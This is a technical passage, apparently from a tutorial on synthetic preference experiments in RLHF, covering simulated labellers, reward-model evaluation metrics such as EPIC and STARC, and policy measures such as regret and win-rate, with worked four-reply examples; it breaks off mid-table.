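Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the teachers that give wrong labels. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip worked better than Oracle, probably because Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which pushes their scores apart. Softening the labels, so that the learner aimed for 95% confidence instead of certainty, barely helped against mistakes.

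*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. It measures performance by total true reward on the walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, and by success rate on Button Press and Hammer.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | 30% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 125 |
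| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 22% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 9% |

Only the mistakes had a clear effect. Each score in the first four columns is an average of five runs, which often differed widely. The Quadruped oracle score, for example, has a standard deviation of 194, so the apparent benefit of ties and skips there could be chance. The damage from mistakes is much larger, even though Cheng and colleagues gave the learner at least twice as many labels at a 30% error rate as at rates below 20%. At a 10% error rate, PEBBLE still scored 749 on Walker and succeeded 93% of the time on Button Press.

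The paper's own method, RIME, discards labels to which the reward model assigns a very low probability and reverses those with a probability below one in a thousand. With 500 labels on Walker, it scored 909 at a 10% error rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels raised the score at 30% to 741. A 30% error rate is plausible for human labelers, since five students with no robotics training disagreed with a scripted teacher on nearly 40% of labels in another task.

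Random flips are still a fairly mild error. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the learner can recover the right order for any pair that is labelled often enough. A short-sighted teacher makes the same mistake every time, so more labels only make the learner more certain of the wrong order.

### Summed reward or regret

Every B-Pref teacher judges a clip by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but not yet hitting it, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

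They propose that labellers compare regret instead. Here regret belongs to a clip, not a policy, and measures how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V* is the most reward an agent can still earn from a given state. Putting regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of summed reward, with lower regret winning more often, gives a second way to generate labels.

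In a contextual bandit with fixed rewards, the two rules are identical. Both responses start from the same context and end the episode, so V*(start) cancels and V*(end) is zero. The choice between the rules matters if the experimenter asks for comparisons of unfinished replies, because a poor opening may still lead to a good answer.

To compare the two rules, Knox and colleagues generated 100 small grid worlds in which a delivery van has to reach a destination. They labelled the same pairs of three-step clips with each rule, then fitted a reward to each set of labels using a learner that assumed the rule behind them. With 300 labels, learning from regret labels produced a near-optimal policy in 97 worlds, and learning from summed-reward labels did so in 86. With 3,000 labels, the counts were 96 and 91.

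They also gave each learner the other rule's labels. Each rule's labels were most useful to the learner that assumed that rule. Assuming regret when the labels came from summed reward did more damage than the reverse. An experimenter who uses one rule for both labelling and learning will therefore overestimate how well the method works on labellers who follow the other rule.

Knox and colleagues then collected labels from people, while keeping the reward hidden from the learner. They taught online workers the delivery task, with rewards expressed as dollar gains and losses, and asked them to compare clips. After removing workers who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 of the 143 workers. On held-out preferences, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

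People didn't follow the regret rule exactly either. A model with separate weights for the starting state, the rewards and the end state reached 0.55, and its weight on the starting state was only about half what the regret rule assigns. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, similar to the flips in B-Pref, didn't improve any of these models. That is some evidence against random errors at a constant rate, though the screening had already removed the most careless workers.

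One of their results shows that a learner can fail badly when the labels leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, but it can change whether the van should finish quickly or keep driving. When the human data contained no clips that ended early, the summed-reward learner's policy scored −12.7 and the regret learner's scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. When the data included such clips, both learners reached near-optimal policies on the full dataset. This problem doesn't arise in a bandit, where every episode has one step and the constant cancels.

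### Biased ratings and biased comparisons

A labeller could also rate each response on an absolute scale. Whether ratings or comparisons train a policy more efficiently depends on how the experimenter models bias, as Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*.

In this model, a rating is a distorted version of the true reward plus noise. The distortion preserves the order of responses on average but can change the distances between them. The main example squares a reward between 0 and 1, so responses worth 0.2 and 0.1 receive average ratings of 0.04 and 0.01, and the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. The noise in this example grows with the reward and occasionally produces extreme ratings.

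For ratings, their results are mostly negative:

- If the data cover some responses poorly, a standard cautious method can keep choosing a bad response. The method marks down responses with few ratings, but an occasional extreme rating can outweigh the deduction. However large the dataset, some world and sampling pattern will cause this failure.
- If the data cover every response equally, the worst-case error with squared ratings shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings. Halving it takes 16 times as many ratings.

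For unbiased Bradley-Terry comparisons, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. But the constant in this bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of context-response pairs. In a world with 4,096 pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is above 10²⁷, so the bound guarantees nothing at any practical sample size.

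Ji and colleagues then remove the advantage they had given comparisons by applying the same distortion to the rewards before the Bradley-Terry draw. With two responses and equal coverage, ratings need fewer than v/4 times as many samples as comparisons, where v bounds the variance of the rating noise, so ratings always need less data when v is 4 or less. Unlike in the earlier results, the noise here produces no extreme ratings, which also favors ratings.

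They conclude that comparisons work well in practice probably because people are less biased when comparing than when rating. That is plausible, but the mathematics does not measure anyone's bias. In a synthetic experiment, an experimenter who distorts the ratings but not the comparisons has largely decided which will perform better.

A reward model can still reach 100% accuracy on the hidden reward if the distortion preserves order, but the labels become noisier wherever the distortion shrinks the gap between two rewards. In the squared example, telling 0.2 from 0.1 takes about 11 times as many comparisons as without the distortion.

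### When no single reward fits

All these rules start from one reward function, but labellers in a group may have different ones. Suppose everyone values correctness at 2 points, while half the labellers add a point for short replies and the other half add a point for long ones. For the second half, A, B, C and D are worth 1, 2, −1 and 0. With equal numbers of labels for all six pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit gives A and B the same score, and C and D the same score 1.83 points lower.

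The fitted reward model gets the shared preference nearly right, but the groups' opposing preferences cancel out. A policy that maximises the fitted score and splits ties evenly earns 1.5 from each group. If the context x included the user's group, the policy could earn 2 from everyone, and r*(x, y) would again be a single function.

Opposed preferences can also make the reward model rank replies in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer reply P to reply Q by 3 points, and 40% prefer Q by 10. On average, Q is better by 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 10 = 2.2 points. But P wins 57% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward model scores P higher by 0.29. This happens because the logistic function levels off, so a 10-point preference affects the labels only slightly more than a 3-point one. The reward model predicts the labels as well as any model could without knowing who is answering, but it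 ranks the pair incorrectly if the experimenter defines the hidden reward as the average across labellers.

A mixed group can also produce a cycle. Take three equal groups with deterministic preferences:

- the first ranks A above B above C;
- the second ranks B above C above A;
- the third ranks C above A above B.

Suppose two thirds of labellers prefer reply A to reply B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. If each pair appears equally often, every reply wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. The best strict ranking agrees with 56% of labels, while a model that stored a separate prediction for each pair would agree with 67%.

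If the pairs don't appear equally often, the fit does produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on which pair is most common. When 80% of comparisons are between A and B and the other two pairs supply 10% each, the fit puts A 0.56 points above B, with C halfway between. A policy trained on these scores always gives A, although two thirds of labellers prefer C to A. If most comparisons were between B and C instead, the policy would always give B.

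In this example, each labeller still has a consistent ranking, so the experimenter can assign rewards to each group and grade the policy on the average reward. If a single labeller's preferences form a cycle, no r* can represent them, and the experimenter has to grade policies by win-rate instead. With the same two-thirds majorities, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C, while a policy that picks A, B and C with equal probability wins half its comparisons against any opponent.

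## Checking the reward model against the hidden reward

Preference labels carry no information about any part of the hidden reward r* that depends only on the context. Such an offset doesn't change the best response in any context, and it shifts every policy's true value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect regret. A fair check of a reward model therefore has to ignore these offsets.

### Offsets between contexts

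Suppose the four-reply world gains a second, equally common context where every reward is 10 higher. Two reward models give the following scores.

| | Scores for A, B, C, D in context 1 | Scores for A, B, C, D in context 2 | Raw squared error | Correlation over all eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 12, 11, 10, 9 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 50 | 0.22 |
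| Model 2 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 5 | 0.90 |

Model 1 has every gap right and predicts the labels as well as any model can. Model 2 ranks the replies backwards in both contexts, but it scores far better on both statistics because of its offset of 10.

Gleave and colleagues met the same problem when they correlated the total rewards of whole episodes in a task where an agent moves along a line. Two rewards that always lead to the same best policies had a distance of 0.56, where 0 means perfect correlation and 1 means perfect reversal. They were this far apart because the episodes started in different places, and each starting place had its own offset.

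Centring removes the offsets. In each context, the experimenter subtracts the average score:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − Σᵧ' μ(y'|x) r(x, y'),

where μ is a fixed distribution over responses, the same one for the reward model and for r*. With equal weights, the hidden reward becomes 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 in both contexts. Model 1 now has zero error and a correlation of 1, while model 2 has a correlation of −1. Comparing score differences within pairs works just as well. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, the average squared error in the differences is exactly twice the centred squared error.

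### When the labels fix the scale

Unlike deterministic labels, Bradley-Terry labels reveal the size of the gaps between rewards, though they fix the scale only if the learner knows the rationality constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this difference between the two kinds of label remains even with unlimited data.

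That analysis can compare episodes with different starting states, which leaves a single free constant in the reward. In RLHF, labellers usually compare replies to the same prompt, so there is a separate free constant for each prompt.

Skalse and colleagues count data as sufficient for a purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer for that purpose. The order of the replies is sufficient for finding the best one in each context, but the best policy under a KL penalty also depends on the gaps in reward between replies. If the labels don't fix the scale, the experimenter should multiply the centred scores by the positive factor that best fits r̃* before measuring their error.

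### What each measure catches

The table compares three reward models. The first swaps the top two replies, scoring A, B, C and D as 1, 2, 0 and −1. The second swaps the bottom two, and the third doubles every true reward. All six pairs of replies have equal weight, and the labels are sampled from a Bradley-Terry model using the true reward r*.

| Measure | Swaps A and B | Swaps C and D | Doubles r* |
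|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hidden reward | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy on labels | 74.1% | 74.1% | 81.8% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Centred squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Centred squared error after rescaling | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average error in predicted win probability | 15.1 points | 15.1 points | 11.6 points |
| Picks the best reply | no | yes | yes |
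| Share of the possible gain from picking | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy on the hidden reward weights every pair equally, so misranking two nearly equal replies lowers it as much as misranking the best and the worst. Accuracy on labels penalizes mistakes on close pairs less, because the labels themselves split almost evenly on those pairs. It should be reported with its ceiling, because 74.1% looks mediocre without the information that label noise limits even a perfect model to 81.8%.

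*Rank correlation* measures how well two orderings agree. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so there is no need to report both. Spearman's version correlates the ranks and penalises a reply more heavily the further apart its two ranks are. Neither version measures the size of the gaps in reward between replies. An experimenter should compute either one within each context and then average across contexts.

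Centred squared error reflects the gaps between rewards, but it rates the model with doubled scores worst of the three even though that model ranks every reply correctly. Rescaling the scores before computing the error removes the effect of the doubling. Whether to rescale depends on the policy training, because a policy trained on doubled scores moves further from the reference policy under the same KL penalty.

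A reward model is *calibrated* if the responses it expects to win 73% of the time do win 73% of the time. With human labels, calibration is usually measured by grouping pairs with similar predictions and comparing the average prediction with the share of wins. Errors within a group can cancel. The model that swaps A and B has three pairs with a 73% favourite, and those favourites really win 27%, 88% and 73% of the time, or 63% on average. The model's grouped calibration error is 7.7 points, about half its average error on individual pairs. A synthetic experiment needs no grouping because r* gives the true probability for each pair. A model that predicts 50% for every pair can also be well calibrated if the order within pairs is random, even though its predictions give no information about which response is better.

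Only the last two rows separate the model that swaps A and B from the one that swaps C and D. Agreement on the best reply is all or nothing, so picking a close second counts the same as picking the worst. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) includes a graded version for five responses per prompt. It takes the true reward of the response the model scores highest, subtracts the average true reward, and divides by the highest true reward minus the same average. Applied to four replies, it gives the model that picks B a score of (1 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5), or a third.

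### Which responses to score

All these numbers depend on how often each response appears in the test. The two models that swap a pair have the same accuracy when the test responses come from the uniform reference policy. We can also train a policy on each model with a KL penalty of β = 1 and draw the test pairs from that policy instead, discarding pairs of identical responses.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the reference policy's replies | Accuracy on the trained policy's replies |
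|---|---|---|
| Swaps A and B | 83% | 41% |
| Swaps C and D | 83% | 99% |

Training shifts probability towards replies with high scores. The first policy gives A or B 88% of the time, so the one pair its reward model gets wrong becomes the most common pair in the test. The second policy hardly ever produces the pair its reward model gets wrong.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. It matches the true reward of a maze task except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. On movements sampled from a random policy, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, on the same scale from 0 to 1. On movements from an expert it was 0.00005, because the expert heads straight for the goal. A mixture of random and expert behaviour often got round the wall and then strayed, which raised the distance to 0.397. Policies trained on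 Mirage scored about −30 on the true reward, against −5 for policies trained on the true reward.

In experiments with language models, Wen and colleagues tested whether the choice of test responses affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the final policy's performance. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. Drawing the test responses from the starting policy did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor, but this isn't evidence against drawing them from the trained policy. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changed the policy more aggressively in these experiments, accuracy was most informative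 on pairs of a good response and a middling one. This fits the four-reply example, in which training makes mistakes about the better replies more important.

An experimenter should report each measure on both the reference policy's responses and the trained policy's. Pairs with one response from each policy are also useful because they test whether the reward model correctly judges the change that training made. If a trained policy always gives the same reply, its responses alone provide no pairs to test. Scores on trained policies are also hard to compare across reward models, because different reward models lead to different policies and so to different tests. To rank several reward models, the experimenter can pool responses from the reference policy and all the trained policies and score every model on the same pool.

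### Distances that ignore harmless changes

In tasks with many steps, two rewards can differ by more than a constant and still have the same best policy. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s', where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The bonus added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the total added over a long episode depends only on the starting state. In a bandit, shaping reduces to an offset for each context.

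Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both shaping and scale. It first converts each reward R into a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where the expectation is over randomly chosen states S and S' and a random action A. Any shaping cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). When γ is zero, as in a one-step problem, the standard form is simply the reward centred in each context. Both models that swap a pair have ρ = 0.8 and an EPIC distance of 0.32, and the doubled model has a distance of zero.

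The distance comes with a guarantee. The regret from using the best policy for the learned reward, in place of the best policy for the true reward R, is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures coverage. K must be large enough that neither best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of these policies uses, no such K exists and the guarantee fails.

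The bound guarantees that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to predict the actual regret. In the four-reply world with uniform coverage, K is 4. If ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the rewards, the bound for a distance of 0.32 is about 25, although regret can't exceed 3. The actual regret is 1 for the model that swaps A and B and 0 for the model that swaps C and D.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that a reward can be large while the difference between the best and worst policies is tiny, so a bound proportional to ‖R‖ may permit the loss of everything at stake. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics also remove changes that have no effect in the particular environment, such as rewards for impossible transitions. They then divide each standardised reward by its size and measure the distance d between the results. If the learned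 reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d,

where J is a policy's expected true reward and U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form. For any two rewards, some pair of policies exists for which following the learned reward loses at least a fixed multiple of (max J − min J) · d. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order.

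Because these bounds cover every pair of policies and not just the best ones, STARC also rates the two models that swap a pair as equally bad. The model that swaps C and D leads to the best policy when fully optimised, but it gives the same score to a policy that always gives D and one that gives C two thirds of the time and A one third. Their true values are −1 and 0.67, so choosing the wrong one could lose more than half the total range of 3. This caution is appropriate if the optimiser might stop anywhere, but excessive if the experimenter knows that the policy will be fully optimised.

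Both distances are easy to compute in small tabular environments and harder to compute elsewhere. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's standard form requires scores for transitions unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores may be inaccurate. When Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances from samples in a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the real distance is zero. They suspect this happened because the estimate sums absolute values, so noise can only increase it. The estimates still put their test rewards in the expected order. In their random tabular environments, where such noise is not a problem, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

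### Evaluation without the true reward

All these measures require r*. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed one that doesn't. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) needs only pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories, and it works as follows:

1. Treat the preferred trajectories as the work of an expert, and estimate from them how much total reward each action leads to if the expert takes over afterwards.
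2. Train a starting policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Shift the policy repeatedly towards actions with high estimates, and save a series of versions. If the estimates are exact, each version is better than the last.
4. Run every version from the same starting states and rank the versions by the total reward that the candidate reward model gives them.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which the versions were made, averaged over starting states.

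Wang and colleagues tested it on a grid world where an agent must find a key and open a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared it with TAC, an earlier measure that checks the reward model's preferences between pairs.

| Reward under test | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, HalfCheetah | TAC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
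| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Constant (grid world) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

PPAC separated the flawed rewards where TAC could not. However, the test favoured PPAC, because the method assumes that the preferred behaviour is optimal, and in this experiment it was nearly optimal. Wang and colleagues trained their expert agent on the true reward until it performed well, and took the rejected trajectories from an earlier stage of the same training.

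Ordinary preference data doesn't meet that assumption, because a preferred reply only has to beat one alternative. With Bradley-Terry labels spread evenly over the six pairs in the four-reply world, A makes up only 43% of the winners, and the winners' average reward is 1.1, far below the optimum of 2. PPAC would treat this mixture as expert behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates from limited data make the ordering of the policies less reliable, and that a high score validates the reward model only on the behaviour that the trajectories cover. They did not test PPAC on language models. A synthetic preference experiment would be a good way to do so, since the experimenter could compute PPAC from realistic labels and check the results against r*.

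### The reward inside a DPO policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) produces no separate reward model, but the same measures apply to it. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum by which the formula divides to make the probabilities add up to one. The last term depends only on the context, so it cancels in every comparison, and centring removes it. The experimenter can use the first term, the *implicit reward*, as the score. For a language model, this takes only the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to a response.

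Suppose DPO with β = 1 turns the uniform reference policy into one that gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 24%, 64%, 9% and 3%. The implicit rewards are about −0.05, 0.95, −1.05 and −2.05. After centring, they match the rewards of the model that swaps A and B, so every number in that model's column also applies to this policy.

The implicit reward can rank replies differently from the policy's own probabilities. If the reference policy gives the better of two replies 1% of the time and DPO raises this to 4%, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the worse reply 96% of the time. Experimenters therefore need log-ratios to measure the implicit reward's accuracy and probabilities to determine what users will receive.

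With DPO, the experimenter also can't attribute a bad result to an optimiser that failed to maximise the proxy, as they could with a separate reward model, because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the matching KL penalty. The choice of test responses still matters at least as much, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how well a DPO policy generalises beyond its training distribution compared with learning from an explicit reward.

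## Checking the policy: true value, regret and win-rate

Users see the policy's responses, not the reward model's scores, so an experimenter has to evaluate the policy as well as the reward model. The most direct measure is the policy's true value. Regret and win-rate are also common, and each has several definitions that can give different results.

### Measuring true value

Suppose training turns the uniform reference policy in the four-reply world into one that gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Its true value is

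0.644 × 2 + 0.237 × 1 + 0.087 × 0 + 0.032 × (−1) = 1.493,

compared with 0.5 for the reference policy.

If the experimenter has to estimate this from n sampled replies, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the replies' hidden rewards. Here s is about 0.79, so 100 replies give a standard error of about 0.08.

If the contexts are also sampled, with k replies from each of m contexts, the standard error is

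√(B/m + W/(mk)),

where B is the variance of the policy's average reward between contexts and W is the average variance within a context. Extra replies per context reduce only the second term. Take the earlier world in which a quarter of the traffic comes from a context with reversed rewards. A policy that always gives A has no variance within a context, so 100 sampled contexts leave a standard error of 0.13 however many replies the experimenter draws from each.

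Testing both policies on the same contexts can matter more than sample size. In the world where one of two equally common contexts adds 10 to every reward, the trained policy's true value is still 0.993 higher than the reference policy's. With 100 contexts per policy and one reply per context, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.72 if the contexts are sampled separately for each policy and 0.14 if both policies get the same ones.

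### The best policy under a KL penalty

The probabilities in this example come from the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which takes only a few steps to derive. For a single context, a policy trained on reward r with a KL penalty of weight β tries to maximise

J(π) = Σᵧ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Define a candidate policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

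where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Solving this for r, as DPO does, and substituting the result into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum. Any other policy falls short by β times its KL divergence from π_r.

With β = 1 and the hidden reward r* used as the reward, exp(r*) is 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368 for the four replies. The equal reference probabilities cancel, so dividing each number by the total of 11.475 gives the probabilities above. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.439 nats from the reference policy and a penalised value of 1.054. A policy that always gives reply A has a true value of 2, but its KL divergence is 1.386 nats, so its penalised value is 0.614.

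*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A reply that the reference policy never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. A rare reply needs strong evidence to become common. If the reference policy gives A once in 10,000 replies and splits the rest evenly, the optimum for r* gives A about 0.05% of the time at β = 1 and 87% of the time at β = 0.1.

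### Which policy to measure regret against

Ji and colleagues measure regret against a policy that gives the best response in every context. In the four-reply world that policy has a true value of 2, so even the exact optimum for r* at β = 1 has a regret of 0.507. This regret is the hidden reward users miss out on, but it comes entirely from the KL penalty the experimenter chose.

To leave out the loss caused by the penalty, the experimenter can compare the policy with the best one within the same KL limit. The formula for π_r gives that best policy when the experimenter puts r* into it and adjusts β, using one value for all contexts, until the average KL divergence reaches the limit. Wen and colleagues measure regret against this best policy and divide it by the gap between the highest and lowest true values possible within the limit. With a limit of 0.439 nats, true values in the four-reply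 world run from −0.493 to 1.493. A policy with a true value of 1.086 has a regret of 0.407, or about a fifth of that range.

For a language model, finding the best policy within a KL limit is usually impractical, as is stopping training at an exact KL divergence. Wen and colleagues instead train a second policy on the gold reward model with the same algorithm and settings. The optimiser's weaknesses affect both policies, so the difference between them mostly reflects errors in the reward model.

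The table shows these comparisons for the exact optimal policies at β = 1 under r* and under each of the three flawed reward models from the previous section.

| | r* | Swaps A and B | Swaps C and D | Doubles r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.493 | 1.086 | 1.438 | 1.845 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.439 | 0.439 | 0.439 | 0.931 |
| Regret against the best response | 0.507 | 0.914 | 0.562 | 0.155 |
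| Regret against the best policy at the same KL | 0 | 0.407 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Regret against the policy trained on r* | 0 | 0.407 | 0.055 | −0.352 |
| Shortfall in penalised value | 0 | 0.407 | 0.055 | 0.140 |
| Normalised Drop Ratio | 1 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1.35 |

The choice of comparison makes little difference for the two models that swap a pair, apart from the fixed amount the penalty subtracts. It matters most for the model that doubles r*. The policy trained on that model moves further from the reference policy than the one trained on r*, and so earns more hidden reward. Its regret is therefore negative if the experimenter compares policies trained with the same settings, and zero if they compare policies at the same KL divergence. Penalised value, which *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* uses for its regret, subtracts a penalty for the extra movement.

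The last row is the measure that Wen and colleagues use in their experiments, the *Normalised Drop Ratio*:

(J(π) − J(π_ref))/(J(π*) − J(π_ref)).

J is true value with no penalty, π is the policy trained on the reward model, and π* is the policy trained on r* with the same settings. A ratio of 1 means no loss, 0 means no improvement over the reference policy, and a negative ratio means training made the policy worse. Higher is better, even though the paper treats the ratio as a measure of regret. One minus the ratio is the share of the possible gain that was lost, which is 41% for the model that swaps A and B.

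Dividing by the gain makes results comparable across hidden rewards with different scales. Wen and colleagues needed this because they used several gold reward models. But the ratio can exceed 1, as with the doubled rewards, and it becomes unreliable when the gain from training on r* is small. If that run gains 0.02 and the run on the reward model gains 0.03, the ratio is 1.5 even though neither policy improved much. Wen and colleagues' main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so two policies trained with identical settings could end up at different distances from the reference policy. An experimenter should therefore report both gains and both KL divergences alongside the ratio.

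### Win-rates depend on the rule

As in the kettle example, a policy's win-rate depends on how the experimenter decides the winner. The next table gives win-rates against the uniform reference policy for two of the policies above.

| How comparisons are decided | Trained on r* | Trained on the model that swaps A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry draws on r* | 67.7% | 60.8% |
| Higher hidden reward wins, ties count half | 74.8% | 64.6% |
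| Higher hidden reward wins, ties left out | 83.1% | 69.5% |

The win-rate also depends on the opponent. Both policies beat the reference policy under every rule, but the second policy's win-rate against the first is only 32.1%, counting each tie as half a win.

If Bradley-Terry draws decide the comparisons, the experimenter can average the pairs' win probabilities, computed from r*, instead of drawing winners. For the policy trained on r*, this roughly halves the standard error. Achieving the same reduction by drawing winners would take about four times as many comparisons.

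*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) counts a tie as half a win and shows that, under this rule, the hidden reward affects a policy's win-rate only through how it ranks each reply among the reference policy's replies. In the four-reply world, A's win-rate is 87.5%, and raising its reward from 2 to 100 would not change that.

The paper also proves that best-of-n sampling can win at most n/(n + 1) of its comparisons with the reference policy. If we draw n + 1 replies from the reference policy and give n to the best-of-n policy and one to its opponent, each reply is equally likely to be the best, assuming no ties. The best-of-n policy therefore wins with probability n/(n + 1). This assumes that the same reward selects the reply and judges the comparison. If a reward model gave replies random scores, best-of-99 sampling would still win 99% of comparisons judged by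 that model, but only about 50% of those judged by the hidden reward. Experimenters should therefore never use the proxy reward to decide a win-rate.

### When win-rate rises and true value falls

Suppose an old policy and a new policy each give one fixed reply per prompt. The new policy's reply has a hidden reward 0.1 higher on 90% of prompts and 10 lower on the other 10%. If the reply with the higher hidden reward always wins, the new policy has a win-rate of 90% against the old one. But its true value is lower, because the average change in hidden reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.91.

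With Bradley-Terry draws, the new policy wins only 47% of comparisons, because a response with an advantage of 0.1 wins just 52% of the time. A win-rate below 50% correctly signals a decline here, but not its size, since losing by 100 on the bad prompts would leave the win-rate at 47%. The win-rate can also be above 50% when true value has fallen. If the new policy's advantage on the good prompts were 1 instead of 0.1, it would win 66% of comparisons and still lose 0.1 in true value.

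Even so, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win-rate is the only evaluation that preference data can support on their own. They prove this from two requirements:

- If there is one prompt and each side has one fixed reply, the policy's score must rise with the probability that its reply wins.
- The score for a mixture of policies, prompts or opponents must be the corresponding average of the separate scores.

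Any measure that meets both is an average of h(p), where p is the probability that the policy's reply wins and h is some increasing function. The ordinary win-rate uses h(p) = p. If h(p) is instead the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the average is the policy's true value minus its opponent's, because under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two rewards. True value is therefore also a kind of win-rate, and the two measures differ in the 90% example because they use different functions for h.

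Zhang and Ranganath object to average reward because real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. That is a good reason for caution with human labels and with simulated labellers whose preferences form a cycle. The objection is weaker when the experimenter chose r* and knows how much each response is worth. In that case, true value should be the main result and win-rate a secondary one.

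The choice of measure matters much less for a policy that gives the best response in every context. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley-Terry model with no KL penalty, the same policy maximises every version of win-rate against every opponent. The measures give different results for policies that don't always give the best response, which include nearly every policy an experimenter will test.

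### Separating reward error from optimiser error

The experimenter can use four runs to measure how much true value is lost because of the reward model and how much because of the optimiser. An exact optimiser and a practical one are each run on r* and on the reward model. The table shows the true values at β = 1 for the reward model that swaps A and B. For illustration, the practical optimiser moves every probability only halfway from the reference policy to the exact optimum.

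| | Trained on r* | Trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
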